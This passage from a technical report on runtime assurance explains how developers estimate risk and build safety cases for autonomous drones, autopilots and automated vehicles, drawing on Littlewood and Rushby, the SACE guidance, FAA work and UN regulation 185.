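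The ranking is only as reliable as the evidence for each number. To support a 1% failure rate for landing, the developer needs about 300 landings without a failure. With only 54, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5.4%, which gives a risk of $8.5 \times 10^{-5}$, higher than the figure for command rejection. Supporting the 5% failure rate for command rejection takes about 60 successful trials. A developer with about 60 trials of each action therefore can't show that landing is safer, even if it is.

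The other inputs need different tests. Injecting faults can estimate the detection probability, but only for the kinds of fault the testers thought of. It cannot estimate the rate of false interventions, because every run contains a real danger. The developer has to run the system in ordinary conditions and count the false interventions. The rule of three also applies to hours, so 300 hours without a false intervention would support a rate of at most one per 100 hours.

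### Why failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

A designer might have the monitor reject the command first and land the drone if rejection fails. If the two failures are independent, their rates of 5% and 1% can be multiplied, and the total risk is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, almost all of it from missed detections. But the failures may be related, as they may be when a pilot backs up an automatic recovery. If the problem that makes rejection fail also makes the landing fail half the time, the risk is $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, more than three times as high.

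Two protections can fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, even when separate teams build them and neither affects the other. Suppose one recovery in ten takes place in strong wind. Two recovery actions each fail in 10% of the windy cases and never in calm weather, so each fails 1% of the time overall. Even if their failures in strong wind are unrelated, both actions fail together in 1% of windy cases, or one in 1,000 of all recoveries. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives one in 10,000, which is too low because both actions face the same wind.

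Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula for two protective systems, or channels, $A$ and $B$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P_A P_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the probabilities that each channel fails in a particular situation. The covariance is positive when both channels tend to fail in the same situations. In the wind example it is 0.0009, nine times the product. Developers rarely know its value. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that engineers can't assume it is zero, though a second program can still help considerably.

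### A reliable channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby found a valid way to multiply two probabilities if one channel is very simple. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its assessors required it to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary system has fixed wiring and no software, so it might have no design faults.

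The change is to ask a different question about the simple channel. $P_A$ is still the probability that the complex channel fails when it is needed. $P_B$ is now the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which its design would make it fail. The argument has two steps:

1. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
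2. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fact about its whole design, so it does not depend on the situation. Knowing that the complex channel has failed this time therefore does not make imperfection more likely.

The probability of failure is then at most

$$P_A \times P_B$$

Perfection here means never failing at the critical task. A program proved to meet its specification is still imperfect if the specification omits a hazard.

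This result removes the dependence between failures but leaves a possible dependence between an assessor's beliefs. If the complex channel fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make the simple channel doubtful too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, also treat this as the part of the problem that the product leaves unsolved. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ that a common cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, disables both channels:

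$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1 - C)\,P_A P_B$$

They suggest $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$ as plausible, cautious values for a well-designed system, which gives a result of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or one failure in 50,000. Improving both channels to $10^{-4}$ would reduce their product to $10^{-8}$, but the total would remain at about $10^{-5}$ because the common-cause term $C$ would not change. British nuclear assessors recommend the same figure as a limit for claims about common-cause faults.

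Another method, which Littlewood and Rushby attribute to Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that $P_A$ is below $10^{-4}$ and 90% confident that $P_B$ is below $10^{-4}$. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. The method does not require independent beliefs, but the safety case would have to deal with the remaining 15% doubt.

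### What an unneeded activation adds

Either of Sizewell B's systems can shut down the reactor, so adding the second one also adds a source of unnecessary shutdowns. Littlewood and Rushby call these "Type 2" failures and missed shutdowns "Type 1", the reverse of the usual statistical labels. They extend their result to a primary controller with a simple monitor. With $H$ and $h$ now standing for the harm from a missed and an unneeded activation, the risk per hour is at most

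$$H\,(M_1 + F_A P_{B1}) + h\,(M_2 + F_{B2} P_{B2})$$

$F_A$ is the rate at which the primary controller makes dangerous errors, and $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss one. $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause unneeded activations, and $F_{B2}$ is the rate of those activations if it does. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the rates of missed and unneeded activations caused by parts that the controller and monitor share, such as sensors.

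Even a modest claim about the monitor makes the first term small. If the primary controller makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and $P_{B1}$ is one in 1,000, missed detections occur at most once in a million hours, apart from those due to shared parts. But Littlewood and Rushby leave the response to a larger system around the monitor, so their formula has no term for a recovery that starts and then fails, and a designer has to add one. If the recovery is a landing that fails 1% of the time, failed recoveries would occur about once in 100,000 hours, ten times as often as the missed detections, and further work on the monitor would achieve little.

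The second term requires stronger evidence because unneeded activations can happen whether or not the primary controller makes an error. If these activations could do serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that $P_{B2}$ may have to be as low as one in a million. Tests without any unneeded activations could support a value of about one in 1,000 for $F_{B2}$, in which case a similar value for $P_{B2}$ might be enough.

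Even a correctly implemented monitor can intervene at the wrong time if its trigger condition is a poor sign of danger. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while during the recovery. A proof of the monitor's code would not have prevented this, because the monitor worked as specified.

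How reliably a condition indicates danger varies between situations, so its reliability needs to be measured rather than assumed to be perfect. In the risk formula, that reliability affects both the detection probability and the rate of false interventions.

Suppressing an unreliable warning can be just as dangerous. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate component monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored that component's output unless both fuel computers had failed, and it still counted one as working. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this rule to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed between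 the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. A false alarm would have done little harm, because the pilots would only have gone through their usual checks.

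## Writing the safety case

A risk estimate is convincing only if the developer can show where each number came from and why the list of hazards is complete. In a safety case, the developer divides one large claim, such as "this drone is safe to fly here", into smaller claims that evidence can support. Each recovery action needs its own smaller claims, so a developer who replaces automatic braking with handing control to an operator has to rewrite part of the case.

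### Inside and outside the operating context

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method from the University of York. The developer first defines the operating context, including an "operational domain model" of the conditions the system is meant for. The developer then argues in one half of the safety case that the system is safe in those conditions, and in the other half that it remains safe outside them.

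Recovery actions matter in both halves of the safety case, but developers can easily neglect the second half. The Melbourne drones had a wind limit of 8 m/s, and most of them sank in winds well above it. An argument that covered only flight within the limit would not have addressed those losses.

The safety argument for operating outside the domain has three parts: the system recognises that it is leaving, stays safe as it crosses the boundary, and has a strategy that keeps the risk acceptable once outside.

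Recognising the boundary can be hard. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow, on a day when heavy rain gradually turns to sleet and then to snow. Sometimes no sensor measures the limit. A car with a rainfall limit might rely on its automatic wipers switching to fast, which is acceptable if they switch in lighter rain than the limit. A drone that may fly in steady winds below 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20 km/h, could use a single limit of 12 km/h. It can detect this boundary more reliably, but it loses some permitted flying time.

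Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to consider the system approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each case, the system may detect the boundary too early, too late or incorrectly, or keep that result for too short or too long a time. Gusts, for example, could take a drone in and out of its permitted conditions many times a minute. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so the developer may also need simulation and analysis.

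The guidance models the crossing with four states: inside or outside the domain, with the autonomy on or off. Of the 12 possible changes between states, two should never happen because they switch the autonomy on outside the domain. The guidance describes switching the autonomy off outside the domain as something that "should be safe", but it doesn't repeat the condition it attaches to similar changes, that someone must successfully take control in time. The developer should apply that condition here too, because a drone over the sea with no pilot ready would be uncontrolled after such a change.

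The model also has no state for a recovery controller, which is automatic but is not the primary controller. If a developer adds two states, one for recovery inside the domain and one for recovery outside it, the number of possible changes between states rises from 12 to 30. The developer can dismiss many of these changes with a sentence each, but others, such as a pilot taking over from the recovery controller while the drone is outside its domain, need their own tests.

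How a system should operate outside its domain depends on whether it can get back. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the weather. Spacecraft use "safe modes", in which they turn their solar panels to the sun, point an antenna at the ground and listen for commands. A system may also hand control to an operator where possible. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a driver may need about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, far longer than drivers take on average to first touch the controls.

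The strategy also depends on how much risk is acceptable, and to whom. Engineers at a car company usually make that judgement, but passengers and other road users bear the risk. The guidance therefore asks developers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement. The same reasoning applies to a drone operator who chooses flight termination, because it may hurt people on the ground.

### What the developer no longer has to prove

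Without a monitor, the developer must show that the primary controller meets the level of rigour its function requires. Aviation grades these levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Under the ASTM rule that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the components that bound the primary controller must meet the required level instead. If a neural network performs a level A function, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery controller all need level A evidence.

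The developer still has to prove that the primary controller cannot disable its own protection, for instance by using up processor time that the monitor needs. They must also show that the controller stays within any limits the proof assumes, such as a top speed, unless another trusted component enforces them. The safety case needs a figure for how often the controller makes dangerous errors, because the risk formula multiplies that rate by the chance that the protection fails.

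Evidence about the primary controller can be useful even if it falls short of full certification. Nagarajan and colleagues credit Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, with recognizing that the developer can take partial credit for work already done on the primary controller instead of treating it as a complete black box.

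One aim of the ASTM standard is to let developers upgrade the primary controller after certification with few changes to the approval. Before relying on this, a developer should check whether the new version flies faster, makes errors more often or leaves the machine in states from which nobody has tested recovery. Any of these changes could invalidate part of the safety case, even if the monitor and recovery controller stay the same.

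### How gaps in coverage shrink the operating range

To apply ASTM's coverage rule, the developer describes the intended operating range in terms such as speed, control authority or sensor range, and looks for points that lack a working monitor or recovery. The developer has to close each gap or forbid operation there.

The table applies the rule to a drone that an operator wants to fly in winds up to 12 m/s, both in open country and between tall buildings. The monitor relies on satellite positioning, which is unreliable between buildings. The recovery is to hover, and the drone can hold its position using a downward camera, but only in winds up to 8 m/s.

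| Planned conditions | Monitor works? | Hover works? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, wind up to 8 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open country, 8 to 12 m/s | Yes | No | No |
| Between buildings, up to 8 m/s | No | Yes | No |
| Between buildings, 8 to 12 m/s | No | No | No |

If each row represents a quarter of the planned flying, the monitor works for half of it and so does the hover, but the operator may fly only the quarter where both work. In other cases, the two halves could overlap completely or not at all, so separate figures for the monitor and the recovery don't establish the coverage.

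A rule against flying in winds above 8 m/s works only if someone measures the wind. The wind can also rise above the limit during a flight, and hovering would then fail. The drone needs another action, such as landing at a clear site, and has to start it while the wind is still below the limit.

### The claims behind each action

In a safety case, the credit for an action is the share of dangerous errors that the developer may count as handled by it. Rejecting a command, forcing a safe state and returning control to an operator each require different claims, and the developer loses credit for them in different circumstances.

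| Action | Claims to prove | Evidence | New hazards | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command rejection | The default that replaces the command is safe for long enough | Analysis and tests of the default for each command | An old command stays in force; a necessary swerve is lost | Only for bad commands, and only while the default is safe |
| Command correction | A safe command exists, and the model predicts its effect | Proof for the model; measurements on the machine | The filter finds no answer; the machine gets stuck | Only while model errors stay within their bounds |
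| Safe state | The machine can reach the state from every trigger point and remain there until help arrives | Trials from the worst starting points; endurance tests | A dangerous stopping place; unnecessary stops | The success rate that trials support, for as long as the state lasts |
| Handover | A capable person is available, understands the problem and has time | Measured responses, with every missing response a failure | Confusion about who is in control; a mistaken override | The share of people who recover the machine in the time available |

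A mistaken override is one of the handover hazards that Hawkins and colleagues describe. The system is behaving safely, but an operator who doesn't understand what it is doing takes control and makes the situation worse. Frequent warnings from the system may make this more likely.

A proof holds only for the model used in it, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend combining proofs with tests. The developer also has to show that the proved property captures the safety requirement.

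### A short argument for the drone

The following argument concerns the drone that flies at 12 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The argument's top claim is that, in winds of up to 8 m/s, primary controller errors cause the drone to cross its boundary at most twice per million flight hours. All the figures are invented.

1. The primary controller makes at most one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, according to flight records.
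2. The monitor starts braking at least 37 m from the boundary and misses at most one error in 1,000. The evidence is a proof of its code and 3,000 injected faults without a miss.
3. Once braking starts, the drone stops in time in at least 99% of cases. The evidence is 300 trials without a failure.
4. The stopped drone can hover for ten minutes, long enough for an operator to take over and land it. The evidence is a battery test in an 8 m/s wind.
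5. If the monitor misses an error or the braking fails, the operator prevents the crossing nine times in ten, according to tests with operators.

The trigger distance is the 36.8 m that the drone needs when position, speed, latency and braking are all worse than expected, rounded up. The expected number of crossings per hour is

$$10^{-3} \times (0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01) \times 0.1 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

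This meets the top claim with room to spare, but the argument has serious flaws.

An assessor can look for common-cause failures by listing what each layer depends on.

| Item | Primary controller | Monitor | Braking | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the map display |
| Motors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radio link | No | No | No | Yes |

All four depend on the satellite receiver. If it reports that the drone is 100 m from the boundary when it is really 20 m away, the primary controller flies on, the monitor does not react and the operator's map shows nothing wrong. If one dangerous error in ten begins with a wrong position like this, crossings from that cause alone occur $10^{-4}$ times per hour, which brings the total to about 90 times the original estimate. As with the common-cause term in the two-channel formula, a more reliable monitor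 or better braking would not reduce crossings from this cause.

The testers would not have found the problem if they had injected faults only into the primary controller's commands. A second satellite receiver would help if the first one broke, but not against jamming, which could affect both. A position estimate from a camera or a ground beacon would fail for different reasons, and the input manager could compare it with the satellite position.

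Another weakness of the braking trials is that all 300 began in steady flight. Suppose the primary controller is accelerating towards the boundary at 4 m/s² when the monitor intervenes, and the drone takes a second to tilt back and start braking. In that second it covers 14 m and reaches 16 m/s. It then needs another 32 m to stop, or 46 m in all, so it crosses the boundary by 9 m even in still air with perfect sensors. The trials support the third claim only for the transition they tested. The developer should start them from the worst states in which the primary controller could leave the drone, and also test the return of control afterwards.

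The operator's credit is even harder to defend. If braking fails at 37 m, the drone takes only 1.6 seconds to travel the 19 m to its 18 m stopping distance. An operator who needs 5 seconds cannot help, however well operators did in tests that gave them more time. An operator who was already watching might notice the danger sooner, but the case would need evidence that operators usually are watching. Without the fifth claim, the estimate rises to $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ crossings per hour, more than five times the limit in the top claim.

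The developer can repair the argument by adding an independent position source, increasing the trigger distance and removing the fifth claim. The operator still has a role in the fourth claim, where there are minutes to respond. The developer would need about 3,000 braking trials without a failure, instead of 300, to meet the original target without the operator's credit. Alternatively, the developer could accept a less ambitious top claim or add another layer, such as a parachute with its own sensor and power supply.

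### The FAA's case for a light-aircraft autopilot

In *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance*, Skoog and Hook (2019) sketched a safety case for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Loss of control causes more than 40% of fatal accidents in light aircraft, and even a simple autopilot could prevent many of them. But installing a basic certified autopilot in a Cessna 182 cost $20,000 to $25,000, sometimes more than the aircraft was worth. Skoog and Hook proposed pairing a cheap, uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor that disconnects the autopilot when necessary and returns control to the pilot.

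They gave four example arguments and left a complete safety case to later work.

| Argument | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| The pilot is responsible for the aircraft's safety | The pilot's training and certification |
| The autopilot works only under the pilot's authority | Assurance that only the pilot can engage it and can disengage it at any time |
| The autopilot cannot operate in an unsafe region | Assurance that the monitor disengages it there, and that the aircraft is controllable within a defined region |
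| The autopilot cannot cause a loss of control | A monitor that disengages it early enough, and a qualified pilot with time to react |

The system was intended not to reduce confidence in existing light aircraft. This aim makes the safety case easier to make, because regulators already accept a licensed pilot in control. The developer has to show that the pilot is never worse off with the autopilot than in the same aircraft without the autopilot.

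A pilot's ability to recover the aircraft after the autopilot fails is hardest to show for the pilots who would benefit most from an autopilot. The FAA's accident group expected autopilots to halve loss-of-control accidents at night and in cloud, where pilots can become disoriented. If the autopilot disconnects in cloud, the recovery controller is that same disoriented pilot. The training behind a licence doesn't prove that the pilot knows which way is up at that moment. Skoog and Hook acknowledge that the pilot must be able to recover the aircraft when the autopilot fails, and suggest a parachute as an alternative.

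In early tests, they gave a small drone's autopilot deliberately unreliable position data. The monitor returned control to the human pilot several times per flight, so often that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. Some pilots testing the F-16's ground-collision system were similarly confused, thinking they had flown a recovery that the system had started. Skoog and Hook concluded that a pilot needs a prompt and forceful alert when control changes hands. The four arguments do not include a claim that the pilot notices the change, so a full case should add one.

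The study also calculated how the pilot's reaction time affects the safe region. In its simplified model, the aircraft must not bank beyond 90 degrees, and the controls can sustain a roll of at most 45 degrees per second. If the aircraft is rolling away from level at $p$ degrees per second when the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot applies full opposite control after $t$ seconds, it rolls a further

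$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{p}{2} - 22.5\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{p\,e^{-2t}}{45}\right)$$

The first term is how far the aircraft rolls before air resistance stops it, if the pilot does nothing. The second is how much the pilot reduces that distance. At 45 degrees per second, the results are as follows.

| Pilot's response | Further roll | Latest bank angle for disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 6.9° | 83.1° |
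| After 0.5 s | 15.5° | 74.5° |
| None | 22.5° | 67.5° |

A pilot who takes two seconds to respond reduces the roll by only 0.4 degrees, so the designer may as well assume no response. If the designer assumed an immediate response, the monitor would disconnect the autopilot more than 15 degrees too late for this pilot.

The formula assumes that the controls return to neutral on disconnection. If they stayed at full roll, where the autopilot had left them, the aircraft would keep rolling at 45 degrees per second, or 90 degrees in the two seconds the pilot takes to respond. Disconnection would then be unsafe at any bank angle, including level. As with command rejection, the safety case needs a claim about what the actuators do until the pilot responds.

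### UL 4600 and the UN regulation

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products, written mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition was published in March 2023. The standard requires a safety case that has been independently assessed, and lists many hazards and topics the case must address. It does not set pass-or-fail driving tests or prescribe a recovery action. A developer could use a monitor, but would have to argue that the monitor, its recovery action and the parts they share are adequate.

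The new UN regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, was voted on in June 2026 and will also require a safety case once it takes effect. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries had six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries do so, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet.

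Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A parallel global technical regulation covers countries that bring the rules into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring manufacturers to validate the system in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and to keep monitoring it after deployment.

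The rules distinguish between automated driving features that need a fallback user and those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a car with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a stable stopped state. A manufacturer's safety case therefore cannot rely on the user alone. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE proposes wording to clarify that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their intended conditions.

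Some details of recovery remain unsettled. According to summaries published by GlobalAutoRegs, four countries and a European road-safety group proposed at an October 2026 meeting that a car should reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over and increase it again if the car's response becomes unsafe. Britain suggested considering requirements for what a car does when it expects remote support and none arrives, as happened to Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Britain also found requirements in regulation 185 that have no matching assessment. A manufacturer should therefore build its safety case from the requirements rather than from the list of assessments.

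The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), already require the manufacturer to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk over its lifetime. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft global regulation. It is also updating its voluntary guidance and has listed the safety case as a possible chapter.

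### Updating the case from intervention records

A safety case written before deployment relies on predictions. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) point out that runtime assurance is part of the design but affects safety only in operation. The top claim in the York method covers the system's entire operational life, although the guidance stops at deployment. Records of real interventions can show whether the predictions behind that claim were right.

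For each intervention, the system should record the state of the machine, the command that triggered the intervention, the recovery chosen and the safety margin left at the end. It should also record when the primary controller regained control and what any operator did. An engineer can then replay the event in simulation without the intervention to judge whether the danger was real.

For example, a fleet might have flown 200,000 hours under a safety case that predicted one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, one false intervention per 100 hours and a recovery that fails at most 1% of the time.

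| Quantity | Predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in real danger | 200 | 500 |
| False interventions | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Failed recoveries | At most 1% | 4 of 500, or 0.8% |

The rate of false interventions is close to the prediction, but the primary controller makes dangerous errors at least 2.5 times as often as claimed. Recovery failed four times in 500, which appears to meet the 1% target, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.8%, so the records do not yet support the claim. If the error rate is right and the recovery failure rate is as high as this bound, failed recoveries occur 4.6 times as often as the safety case allowed.

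Intervention records cannot show how often the monitor misses a danger, because a missed detection produces no intervention. To find missed detections, the developer has to examine boundary crossings, accidents, complaints and a random sample of journeys on which the monitor did nothing. Fewer interventions could mean that the primary controller has improved or that the monitor's sensor has deteriorated.

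Waiting for failures is slow and dangerous, so developers also use safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal a problem before it causes an accident. If the drone's safety case predicts that it will always stop at least 5 m from the boundary, a stop at 2 m contradicts that claim even if no accident follows. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 tested such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, when a crash was randomly paired with normal driving, following distance scored the crash as more dangerous in about 88% of pairs, and time to collision did so in about 83%. The indicators can therefore recognise dangerous driving, but these results don't establish that a fleet with better scores will have fewer crashes.

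The UN's proposed guidance separates monitoring of the driving system from evaluation of the manufacturer's safety management. Both matter, because a company can record every intervention without anyone reviewing the records. The events recommended for the cars' data recorders include activations, exits from the intended conditions and fallback responses. A safety filter may correct thousands of commands without triggering any of these events, so a developer who relies on command correction should log the corrections separately.

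The developer should decide before deployment what to do when the records contradict a claim. In the fleet example, the operator could keep the drones farther from people or lower their speed limit until engineers find the cause of the extra errors. If the engineers then change the recovery controller, they must restart its count of successful trials from zero. If they change only the primary controller, the recovery trials remain valid for the starting states they covered, but the developer must remeasure the error rate.
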